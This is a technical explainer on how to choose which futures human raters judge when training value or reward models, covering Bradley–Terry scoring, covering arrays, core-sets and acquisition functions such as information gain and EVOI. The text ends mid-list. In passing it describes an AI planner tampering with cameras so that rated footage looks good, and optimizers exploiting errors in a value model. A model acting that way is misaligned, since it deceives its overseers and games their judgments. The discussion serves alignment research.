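# Choosing which possible futures to show raters when training a model of human values

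## Value models, queries and the problem of unjudged futures

A value model is a learned function that scores possible futures by how good people would judge them. To build one, engineers show people some futures, record their judgments, and fit a function that reproduces those judgments and extends them to futures nobody has judged. Machine-learning papers usually call this function a reward model. Its scores replace human judgments where asking a person would take too long. For example, a system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of simulated experience, which is too much for a person to watch.

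A future is a course of events, or the outcome of one, in a form that a person can inspect and a function can take as input. It may be a text (such as a chatbot's answer or a written account of what a plan would lead to), a video clip, or a trajectory, which is a step-by-step record of situations and actions. Roboticists often reduce a future to a short list of features, such as how far a cup tilted or how close a robot's arm came to an obstacle, and learn a weight for each. Raters are the people who judge futures, and a query is one question to a rater about a single future or a pair of them.

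Raters can answer queries about only a small fraction of possible futures, so a person or an algorithm has to choose which ones to ask about. The value model will be wrong about some futures, and the choice of queries strongly affects which ones.

### How a choice between two futures becomes a score

Most value models learn from pairs of futures, with a rater picking the better one in each pair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used pairs because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Raters compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari video games. For each judgment, the researchers recorded the two clips and which one won, counting a tie as half a win for each. They left out pairs that a rater could not compare, so the value model learned nothing from them.

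Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If future A has the score $r_A$ and future B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, so the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. The chance would be 95% if A led by three points and 50% if the scores were equal. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins.

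Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from recorded choices. For each choice, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the value model gave to that choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the function to reduce the total penalty, so if raters kept picking B, its score would rise and A's would fall. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%, however large the gap in scores.

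Only the difference between two scores matters, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% probability that a rater prefers the higher-scored option as scores of 2 and 1, so no set of comparisons can determine the absolute level. For language models, the scoring function is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

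### The training loop

Value models for AI systems usually grow up alongside the system they are meant to guide. The 2017 experiments show the full cycle:

1. **Propose futures.** The system acts in its simulated world under its current policy, the rule by which it picks actions, and software cuts the footage into clips.
2. **Choose queries.** The software draws about ten times as many pairs of clips as the raters will see. It keeps the pairs on which three value models, trained on resampled versions of the same judgments, differ most.
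3. **Collect judgments.** Contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task compare the clips, at three to five seconds a pair.
4. **Refit.** The value model trains again on all the comparisons so far.
5. **Optimize.** Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, changes the policy to raise the predicted score. The new policy then produces new footage, and the cycle starts over.

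On eight simulated robotics tasks, the system performed nearly as well when trained on 700 human comparisons as when trained on the true score. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Across these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

The timing of queries affects what the value model learns. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their queries at the start, the clips came from an untrained player, and the value model captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it rallied endlessly.

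The query budget is the number of queries someone can pay for. In 2017, about 5,000 comparisons of short clips took five hours, which would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. Rating time grew approximately in proportion to clip length. If weighing two written futures takes ten minutes, a rater can make only thirty judgments in five hours.

Coverage is how well the judged futures represent those an optimizer could choose. A thousand judgments of nearly identical clips can give worse coverage than fifty of varied ones. An acquisition function is a formula that scores how useful a candidate query would be. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the generic rule as

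$$q_{t+1} = \arg\max_{q \in C_t} A_t(q)$$

The next query is the one in the pool $C_t$ of available queries with the highest usefulness score $A_t$. In the 2017 loop, $A_t$ was the disagreement among the three value models.

An optimizer is any process that picks or brings about futures with high predicted value. The simplest is best-of-N selection: generate N candidates and keep the top scorer. Planning and reinforcement learning are stronger ones. To track how far an optimizer has moved from where it began, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities $P(x)$ of the new policy with the probabilities $Q(x)$ of a reference policy, usually the one before optimization:

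$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If the two policies behave identically, the divergence is zero. If the new policy always produces one particular future, the divergence is log 2 (about 0.7) when the reference policy produced that future half the time, and log 1000 (about 6.9) when it produced it once in a thousand times. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the divergence from the predicted value during training to keep the system from drifting far from its starting point. The raters mostly judged futures near that starting point, so a large divergence is a rough sign that the value model is scoring futures unlike those it learned from.

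### Two value functions that ordinary queries cannot separate

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, described the central difficulty in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), before any of these experiments. He imagines a training set of real cases in which people rate happy human beings highly and pointless human suffering poorly. This data fits a function that values happy humans, but it also fits one that values human-shaped things that look happy, and the second function would rate a world full of smiling animatronic dolls very highly.

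A simplified version shows why more data of the same kind does not help. Suppose the first function counts happy humans and the second counts happy-looking, human-shaped things. In any future without imitations the two counts are equal, so the two functions predict the same probability for every choice a rater could make between such futures. By Bayes' rule, a judgment multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the judgment's probabilities under each. Here that ratio is exactly 1, so the odds stay the same however many of these judgments raters make.

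The rater could instead be asked to choose between ten happy people and twelve smiling dolls with no people. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first function predicts that the rater will almost certainly pick the people, while the second gives that choice a probability of 12%. One answer in favor of the people makes the first function about eight times as likely as the second, and two make it about seventy times as likely.

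So the question takes little effort to answer, but somebody has to think of asking it, because random selection will rarely produce it. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for each Atari game. If imitations turn up in one candidate future in a million, that many random pairs have about a 1% chance of including even one.

A mistake about a one-in-a-million future can matter because an optimizer does not draw futures at random. Soares describes outcomes along three axes: the number of happy-looking figures, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience sits in one small region, where the figures are people about two meters tall. But the highest counts occur when the figures are tiny, and the smallest things that can mimic happiness have little moral worth. An optimizer that maximizes the count therefore leaves the region where predicted and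 true value agree. This is one route to overoptimization, in which predicted value keeps rising while true value stalls or falls.

Today's value models start from language models trained on a great deal of text about what people care about, so the candidate value functions need not start out equally likely. Such a model may well favor people over dolls before it sees any ratings. Soares similarly anticipated that a system with a good enough model of humans might already have the information it needs, and that the hard part would be getting it to use that information in the right way. This is an improvement on starting without that knowledge, as in 2015. But any confidence that the value model learned the right function still comes entirely from pretraining, because the thousands of ordinary comparisons have not tested it.

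Some ambiguities are harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats a source of data as a mapping from value functions to observations. If two functions map to the same observations, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a use can tolerate this ambiguity if any two indistinguishable functions lead to the same output. For example, when the output is a choice of the best future, adding 100 to every score doesn't change the choice, but replacing happy humans with happy-looking dolls in what the function values can change it.

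*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a planner that searches for actions whose predicted camera footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. As long as the cameras work, the footage looks good when things are going well and bad when they are not. After tampering, the footage can look good even when things are going badly, and a rater who sees only the footage cannot tell. Choosing the right future to show the rater is therefore not enough, because the query also has to show what is different about that future.

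Small versions of the problem already appear in robotics. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table by watching a person. If a feature of the person's movements varies, the person may not care about that feature or may not have been paying attention to it. Other features hardly vary, for example when the obstacles sit at the edge of the workspace. The robot identifies which features the demonstrations left unclear and asks for new demonstrations that take those features into account. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses the same gap with preference queries about the neglected features. It starts with a set of candidate features, but nobody has such a set for futures in general.

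### Where the task comes from

Two older fields had been working on how to choose questions. One is active learning, a branch of machine learning that overlaps with what statisticians call optimal experimental design. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) starts from the premise that a learning algorithm can do better with less training if it chooses its own examples. Settles illustrates this with 400 points in two overlapping clusters. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels got 70% of the remaining points right, compared with 90% for one trained on 30 labels near its own dividing line. The queries can come from a pool of existing examples, from a stream, or from the learner itself, which may generate hypothetical cases. Soares's dolls fall within what Settles calls a region of uncertainty, the set of examples on which two models of the same type disagree even though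 they agree on all the labeled data.

The other field is preference elicitation, from decision analysis, which aims to help a particular person make a good decision. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) note that learning someone's full utility function is often infeasible because there are too many possible outcomes. According to *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, they instead ask the single question with the greatest expected value of information, the one whose answer should improve the decision most. Questions about preferences that would hardly change the decision are not worth the effort of asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI assistants that must judge when to ask a user what they meant.

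A value model that ranks 99.9% of futures correctly is excellent by the usual standard of active learning, but it is useless for making decisions if the optimizer picks from the other 0.1%.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from MIRI, states the problem for AI under the name inductive ambiguity identification. The task is to train systems that detect when their training data doesn't determine the right answer, and that query a person only then. The agenda uses a parable about a network trained to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. Its builders later noticed that every Soviet tank had been photographed on a sunny day and every American one on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to measure brightness. A better system would notice that its training data had no Soviet tanks under clouds, and would query a person.

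Asking about everything unfamiliar would not work, though. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and only asks whether brains are necessary long after the programmers have lost interest. The LessWrong page *inductive ambiguity* also cautions that noticing an ambiguity may not be the same task as learning a concept from the fewest queries. An algorithm that rules out candidate functions efficiently must still start with the right candidates.

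Taylor and colleagues found existing methods inadequate for related reasons. Most work on active learning assumed either a very simple set of candidates or test cases that resemble the training cases, but a system that acts on its value model changes which cases it encounters. They also wanted a strong guarantee that the system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. Choosing queries therefore involves deciding which futures to ask about on a limited budget, and asking whether any number of queries could be enough to provide that guarantee.

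## Laying out the space of futures and spreading the first queries

Before raters have judged any futures, there is no value model whose uncertainty could guide the choice of queries. The designer therefore has to choose the first batch based on the layout of the space of futures, which requires a way to write futures down that allows sampling.

One way to lay out the space of futures is to pick features by hand, as roboticists do with the tilt of a cup. Each future is then a list of values for those features, and the designer can write down any combination, including ones that have never occurred. Someone still has to turn the list into text or video for the rater.

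With a learned embedding, the designer doesn't have to name features. A neural network turns each text or clip into a long list of numbers, and similar inputs tend to get similar numbers. Turning an arbitrary list of numbers into a readable future is hard, so designers mostly use embeddings to measure distances between futures in an existing pool.

That pool often comes from a generative model, such as a language model that writes accounts of how a plan might turn out. These futures are usually coherent, but the generator determines how often each kind appears. Novelty-maximizing queries, which push a generator away from what it has already produced, change the mix, but the designer still has no list of what could vary.

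### A toy space of 3.5 billion futures

Suppose a designer uses 20 hand-picked features. They include how long people live, how much freedom they have, how much wildlife survives, how many figures look happy, and how many of those figures feel anything. Each feature has three levels: low, medium and high. The number of possible futures is

$$3^{20} = 3{,}486{,}784{,}401$$

One rater who spent a minute on each future and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 29,000 years to judge them all. The description is still very coarse, since it treats every "medium" amount of wildlife as the same.

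The simplest way to spread the first queries is to sample at random, which gives reliable averages. If a value model predicts the wrong winner in 10% of 1,000 fresh random pairs, its error rate over all pairs is very likely between 8% and 12%. That range would be the same if the space were a million times larger. But the estimate applies only to futures drawn in the same way as the sample, and all the errors could still be in one small region.

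Factorial designs balance the levels of each feature across the chosen futures instead of sampling futures at random. A full factorial design contains every combination of levels, which is infeasible here, so statisticians often use an orthogonal array, a much smaller table in which every pair of levels from two different features appears equally often. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) gives a standard construction that handles up to 40 three-level features in 81 rows. If each row is one future, every such pair appears in nine futures.

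The balance helps separate the features' effects. Futures with plenty of wildlife include long and short lives in equal numbers, so a difference in lifespan cannot be mistaken for a preference about wildlife. If the features' effects add up, a value function for the toy space has 41 unknowns: a baseline and two for each feature. Scores for 81 futures are enough to estimate them.

However, a future's value isn't just the sum of its features' values. Happy faces are worth a lot if there is someone behind them and very little otherwise, but an additive model would count the smiles on Soares's dolls as valuable. Allowing every pair of features to interact adds 760 unknowns, far too many to estimate from 81 scores.

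### Covering arrays

Software testers also have more combinations than they can try. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends covering arrays, which are tables in which every combination of levels for any two features (or any three, or more) appears at least once. Unlike orthogonal arrays, they don't require combinations to appear equally often, so they can use fewer rows. According to NIST (2019), a covering array is never larger than an orthogonal array, and one always exists, whereas some sets of features and levels have no orthogonal array.

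A small example from NIST has four features with two levels each. There are 16 combinations, but five rows cover every pair. With features from the toy space, cut down to yes or no, the five rows are:

| Happy faces | Real experience | Freedom | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns together contain all four combinations of yes and no. The third row is the world of smiling dolls. The designer could include it without thinking of dolls, but had to think of real experience as a feature.

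The full toy space has 190 pairs of features with nine combinations each, or 1,710 pairs of levels, and any single future contains 190 of these pairs of levels. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) lists 14 rows as the exact minimum for ten three-level features, so 20 features need at least 14 futures. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, constructs a 21-row table that works for up to 54 such features, so 21 futures are enough. Known arrays also cover all triples of levels with 75 futures and all combinations of four levels with 315.

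| First spread of the toy space | Futures | Time at a minute each | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 3,486,784,401 | 29,000 working years | Every future appears |
| Orthogonal array | 81 | 1 hour 21 minutes | Every pair of levels appears nine times |
| Covering array for pairs | 14 to 21 | 21 minutes or less | Every pair appears at least once |
| Covering array for triples | 75 or fewer | 1 hour 15 minutes or less | Every triple appears at least once |
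| Covering array for fours | 315 or fewer | 5 hours 15 minutes or less | Every combination of four levels appears at least once |

A random sample of 21 futures would miss about 8% of the pairs, and a random sample of 75 would miss about 6% of the triples. Covering the last few combinations by chance takes many more futures. For ten features with four levels each, Kuhn and colleagues report that 151 tests cover every triple, while random generation needs more than 900.

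The size of a covering array grows in proportion to $v^t \log n$, where $n$ is the number of features, $v$ is the number of levels per feature, and $t$ is how many features the array combines at a time. Going from 20 to 40 features therefore makes the array only about 23% larger. Using finer levels adds many more futures. With ten levels per feature, any three features have 1,000 combinations, so covering all the triples takes at least 1,000 futures.

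Software testing offers some evidence on how many features an array has to combine at a time. Kuhn and colleagues report that in a NASA database application, a single setting was enough to trigger 67% of the failures. Combinations of up to two settings accounted for 93%, and up to three for 98%. None of the failures in the programs they studied needed more than six. But they warn that testing only pairs can miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

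It is still an open question whether judgments of futures follow the same pattern. Some seem to depend on at least four things at once. For example, whether a medical experiment is acceptable may depend on its risk, what the subjects knew, whether they agreed, and whether they could leave.

Software testing also differs in that a crash reveals a bug, whereas the designer can't tell from a low score which of a future's 190 pairs of levels the rater disliked. And 21 scores are too few to determine even the 41 unknowns of the additive model. So the smallest covering arrays are poor training sets on their own. They are better used to check a value model's predictions against raters' judgments on combinations that might otherwise never come up.

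A team that already has judgments can check which combinations of features they cover. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes ways to measure what share of the combinations a set of tests covers, however the tests were produced. If the team had thousands of old comparisons labeled by feature, it could use the same measures to find which pairs of levels no rater has seen.

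Some rows will make no sense. For example, the feature "how much freedom people have" has no valid level in a future without people. Grömping describes the same problem in software, where one option can disable all the others. The simple arrays above don't account for this.

### Core-sets and farthest-point selection

When futures come as a pool of texts or clips with no list of features, the designer can instead spread queries by the distance between futures. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, call this core-set selection, which means choosing a subset so that a model trained on it does nearly as well on the rest. In their image classification tests, many common methods for choosing examples worked badly when picking a whole batch at once, and their own method beat the existing ones by a large margin.

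The method looks for the $k$ points that leave no other point far away:

$$\min_{|S|=k}\; \max_{x}\; \min_{s \in S}\; d(x,s)$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen futures and $d(x,s)$ is the distance between future $x$ and a chosen future $s$. The covering radius $\delta$ is the largest distance from any future to its nearest chosen one. *Cold PAWS* (2023) explains that the guarantee assumes a sufficiently smooth loss and that a smaller radius gives a better bound.

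A simplified version shows why smoothness matters. Suppose true and predicted value each change by at most $L$ points per unit of distance, and the value model is exactly right about the chosen futures. Between any future in the pool and the nearest chosen one, each score changes by at most $L\delta$, so the prediction is off by at most $2L\delta$. Unlike the guarantee from random sampling, this bound holds for every future in the pool, including the one an optimizer would pick, but it doesn't cover futures outside the pool.

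*Cold PAWS* describes the original procedure as measuring distances in the last layer before the output of a network already trained on a few labels. A first batch of written futures has no labels yet, but a pretrained language model could supply the embedding instead.

Farthest-point selection is a quick approximation. It starts with any future and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. In the toy space, the distance between two futures can be the number of features on which they differ. If the method starts with the future whose features are all low, it might next add the all-medium future and then the all-high one. The fourth future would have its features split 7, 7 and 6 among low, medium and high in some order, so it would differ from the nearest of the first three on 13 features.

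After that, progress is slow. Only about 584,000 futures lie within five features of any given one, so it takes at least 5,975 queries to put every future that close to a judged one (the exact minimum is called a covering number).

### The Moral Machine

One of the largest designed surveys of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked which of two outcomes was more acceptable. The car stayed on course in one and swerved in the other, and each outcome killed one to five characters. There were 20 kinds of character, including a doctor, a homeless person, a pregnant woman, a criminal and a dog.

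The scenarios varied in nine factors. Six concerned the characters: humans or pets, social status, gender, age, fitness, and how many would die. The other three were whether the car had to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site's rules for combining these factors allowed about 26 million distinct scenarios.

Each session had 13 scenarios: two for each of the six character factors, and one with characters picked completely at random. Before the other three factors are included, there are 1,421,927 distinct scenarios, of which 1,168,629 test the number of deaths and only 791 test gender. If the site had picked uniformly from the whole list instead of using a fixed quota, 82% of the questions would have been about the number of deaths and one in 1,800 about gender.

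*Inside the Moral Machine* reports a total of 40 million decisions in 18 months. That is not much more than one per scenario, but the analysis did not need many answers to the same scenario because Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a survey method that varies several attributes at once and estimates the average effect of each. As with an orthogonal array, every answer contributes to the estimates for several factors.

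The survey is limited more by its design than by its size. Death was the only possible outcome. Visitors could include injuries and unknown outcomes only in a separate mode, where they built their own scenarios. The 40 million decisions therefore don't show how people weigh a likely injury against a small chance of death.

The form of the question also limited the answers. The results suggested that people want cars to spare some lives over others, for example the young over the old. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the trolley-style choice had produced this apparent preference for inequality. When the only options are to kill the older person or the younger one, someone who thinks the car should ignore age cannot say so. A value model trained on such choices would learn a preference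 that many raters may not have.

The raters were also self-selected, and balancing the scenarios carefully does not make the raters representative. *Inside the Moral Machine* credits much of the traffic to news coverage, social media and livestream celebrities who played through the scenarios for their fans.

### What an even spread misses

The most serious failure is leaving a feature out of the representation, as the Moral Machine did with injuries, because no choice of queries can make up for it. Suppose the toy space had no feature for real experience. Raters would read about happy figures, assume the figures felt something, and judge the futures on that assumption. They could judge all 3.5 billion futures correctly, and their judgments still would not distinguish people from dolls.

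With the feature on the list, the dolls are no longer rare. One random future in nine combines the highest level of happy faces with the lowest level of real experience, compared with the one in a million assumed earlier for futures that nobody had designed. Most of the work of finding the dolls is therefore in identifying the right feature to list.

It therefore helps to include many features. Colbourn's 21 rows are enough to cover the pairs for either 20 or 54 features, although a rater may struggle to keep 54 settings in mind. Embeddings and generators don't remove the problem. If a network gives two futures the same numbers, selection by distance can't distinguish them, and a language model may rarely write about things that people took for granted when they wrote its training texts.

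Distance in an embedding can also be a poor measure of moral difference. "The patient agreed to the operation" and "the patient never agreed to the operation" share nearly all their words, so an embedding may well place them close together. A designer who spreads queries by distance would then tend to ask raters about only one and treat the other as covered.

The toy space has the same flaw, since replacing people with dolls changes only one of its 20 features. If that change alters the value by five points, $L$ is at least 5. After the first three farthest-point queries, the covering radius is 13, so the bound on the error is at least 130 points, on a scale where a three-point lead means a 95% chance of winning. Even with a radius of five, the bound is at least 50 points. Giving morally important features more weight in the distance would help, but those weights are much of what the value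 model is supposed to learn.

Finally, an even spread uses most of its queries on middling futures. Suppose for simplicity that each low level is worth −1 point, each medium level 0 and each high level 1, and that a future's score is the sum of its points. About 96% of the toy futures then score between −7 and 7. Only 48,510 futures, or one in 72,000, score 15 or more, and a strong optimizer would pick from those. A random sample of 5,000 has about a 7% chance of including at least one of these high-scoring futures.

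Many comparisons would also provide little information. In about 63% of random pairs, the scores differ by at least three points, so a value model with roughly the right weights could already predict the rater's answer with at least 95% confidence.

The designer can add the best futures by hand. The all-high future and the 20 that fall one level short of it take only 21 more queries. This works here only because the designer already knows which end of each feature is good.

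## Asking where the value model is unsure

Once the first batch of answers has made some value functions unlikely, the designer can stop spreading queries evenly and ask about futures on which the remaining functions predict different judgments. Acquisition functions score each candidate query on this basis, but they use different measures of how useful an answer would be.

### Four value functions and four futures

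Suppose a town lets an AI system pick one project, and the judgments so far leave four value functions equally likely. Each query describes the outcome of one project, and the rater approves or disapproves. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that raters always approve of an outcome with a positive score, always disapprove of one with a negative score, and are equally likely to do either if the score is zero.

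| Future | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free clinic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A new statue | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A district of smiling dolls | 10 | 10 | 10 | −4 |
| Green paint on the town hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dolls are Soares's. Functions 1 to 3 reward the smiles, while function 4 takes into account that nobody lives there.

Uncertainty sampling is the simplest rule. It picks the query whose answer is hardest to predict. If $p$ is the average predicted probability of approval, the uncertainty is

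$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. All four functions predict approval of the clinic, so it scores 0 bits. They split 2–2 on the statue (1 bit) and 3–1 on the dolls (0.81 bits). The paint also scores 1 bit, because every function gives it a 50% chance of approval. Uncertainty sampling therefore ranks the paint and the statue joint first, ahead of the dolls.

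But the designer learns nothing from asking about the paint. All four functions gave the rater's answer the same probability, so they stay equally likely. The paint still scores 1 bit, and the rule may well pick it again. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes this failure in classification, where the rule can keep returning to regions with noisy answers. This does no harm if every query is equally noisy, but judgments of futures are unlikely to be. People split roughly in half on some moral questions, however often they are asked, and uncertainty sampling would use a large share of its queries on those.

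### Disagreement and information gain

Query by committee, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, scores a query by how much the predictions of several value models differ. If model $k$ predicts approval with probability $p_k$, a common measure of disagreement is the variance of the $p_k$. The variance is 0.25 for the statue, 0.19 for the dolls, and zero for both the clinic and the paint.

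When raters compare two futures, it matters whether the designer measures disagreement about scores or about choices. Suppose one model puts future A three points ahead of future B and another puts it ten points ahead. They disagree a lot about the gap, but they predict a 95% and a 99.995% chance that a rater will choose A. The rater will almost certainly choose A, and that answer will hardly help the designer tell the two models apart. Liu and colleagues list the variance of the score gap as a common acquisition function, but it would overrate this query.

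Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about which value function is right. Houlsby and colleagues call their version Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). For a query $x$ with answer $y$, a value function $\theta$ and past judgments $D$, it is

$$I(x) = H[y\mid x,D]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y\mid x,\theta]\big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer, as in uncertainty sampling. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the designer knew the right value function, averaged over the candidates. For the paint, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the statue and the dolls, the second term is zero because each candidate function predicts a definite answer, so the gains are 1 bit and 0.81 bits.

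The same quantity equals the expected drop in uncertainty about $\theta$, but it is much harder to compute in that form. The designer would have to update the belief once for every possible answer to every candidate query, or 2,000 times for 1,000 yes-or-no queries. The version above needs only the current belief and the predicted answers.

With neural networks, the designer can't list every value function that fits the judgments. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) approximates the belief with an ensemble or dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to get varied predictions. The designer can then score all the candidate queries in parallel, by disagreement or information gain.

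Information gain doesn't reveal mistakes that all the models share. The clinic would score 0 bits even if all four functions were wrong about it. If only one function in a hundred gave the dolls a low score, the question about them would be worth 0.08 bits, about a tenth of its value in the example, and nearly any contested question would rank above it. Networks that start from the same pretrained language model and learn from the same judgments may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

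### Volume removal and the identical options

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used a different measure, volume removal, to teach simulated cars how people want them to drive. Imagine that each candidate value function has a weight equal to its probability. After an answer, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the function gave to that answer. Volume removal picks the query expected to destroy the most total weight. If $\bar p(a)$ is the average predicted probability of answer $a$, the expected loss is

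$$\sum_a \bar p(a)\,\big(1-\bar p(a)\big)$$

In the town example, the score is 0.5 for the statue, 0.375 for the dolls and zero for the clinic. The paint also scores 0.5, because either answer from the rater halves the weight of every function, but this leaves the odds between the functions unchanged.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that even the highest-scoring query can have this problem. For a choice between $K$ options, the formula can never exceed $1-1/K$, and a query that shows the same option $K$ times reaches that limit. A search for the best volume-removal query could therefore end with two copies of one video. They point out that the method had worked in practice because the optimization was hard, so search algorithms usually got stuck on some other query, which was often more informative.

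Information gain repairs this, since identical options give it the lowest possible score of zero. It takes about as much computation as volume removal.

### D-optimal design

Statisticians often plan a whole set of queries in advance, using an approximation of how much each will reveal. Suppose a value model adds up weighted features, and let $\Delta\phi$ be the list of differences between the features of two futures. If $p$ is the predicted probability that a rater picks the first future, the comparison contributes the Fisher information matrix

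$$I(q) = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.05 when the model is 95% sure. The other factor grows with the difference between the two futures, so comparing identical futures contributes nothing. D-optimal design picks the set of comparisons whose summed matrix has the largest determinant. Roughly, this makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible.

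For example, suppose ten comparisons each change either wildlife or freedom by the same amount, and $p(1-p)$ is the same for all of them. The determinant is proportional to the number of wildlife comparisons times the number of freedom comparisons. That product is 0 if all ten are about wildlife, 9 if nine are about one feature and one is about the other, and 25 if there are five of each. Maximizing the determinant therefore spreads the comparisons across features without a separate diversity rule.

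Liu and colleagues describe variants for language models, including one that chooses comparisons and raters together. In these variants, the features are the network's internal representation of a text, which has 4,096 dimensions in a model such as Mistral 7B. The determinant stays at zero until the comparisons vary in all 4,096 directions, so a designer with fewer than 4,096 comparisons has to add a starting matrix representing prior knowledge. The approximation also depends on $p$, and therefore on the weights the designer is trying to learn. It holds only near the current estimate, and Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how well it works for deep networks.

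### Questions that would change the choice

If the town's system had to choose now, it would pick the dolls. Their average score is 6.5, compared with 2 for the clinic and zero for the other two projects.

Chajewska and colleagues' expected value of information (EVOI) measures how much an answer should improve that choice. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) writes it in essentially this form:

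$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_a P(a\mid q)\,EU^*(a) - EU^*$$

Here $EU^*$ is the expected value of the best choice under current beliefs, and $EU^*(a)$ is the same quantity after answer $a$.

Suppose the system asks about the dolls. The rater will approve with 75% probability, in which case the dolls are worth 10. Otherwise function 4 is right, and the system switches to the clinic, which is worth 2. The expected value is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, so the question is worth 1.5 points.

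The statue question is worth nothing because its answer, though it provides a full bit of information, can't change the decision. If the rater approves, functions 1 and 2 remain, and both favor the dolls. If the rater disapproves, functions 3 and 4 remain, and the dolls average 3 points, which still beats the clinic.

| Future | Uncertainty (bits) | Volume removal | Disagreement (variance) | Information gain (bits) | EVOI (points) |
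|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Statue | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Dolls | 0.81 | 0.375 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| Paint | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expected regret methods use the same idea for pairs. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) looks for two plausible value functions where acting on one would be a serious mistake if the other were true. The rater then compares the best future under each. The paper measures regret as a ratio of costs, but differences in score are easier to follow. If function 4 is right and the system acts on function 1, it builds the dolls for −4 instead of the clinic for 2, a loss of 6. If function 1 is right and the system acts on function 4, it loses 8. Functions 1, 2 and 3 all favor the dolls, so confusing them with each other causes no loss. The method would therefore ask the rater to compare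 the dolls with the clinic.

In simulations of a driving task, they compared 3,000 random sets of weights with a hypothetical user's. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting routes fell into a few clusters, because many different weights led to almost the same driving. Much of the effort of estimating the weights more precisely would therefore not have changed how the car drove.

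*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can take only four steps, and only two routes could plausibly be the best. Both routes include a cherry and neither includes a pear, so the person's ratings of cherries and pears don't affect which route is better. The robot needs only two queries, about apples and corn, while a method that tries to learn every rating equally well needs four.

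Their algorithm works in three steps:

1. **Find contenders.** It draws plausible value functions from its current belief and finds a nearly optimal policy for each.
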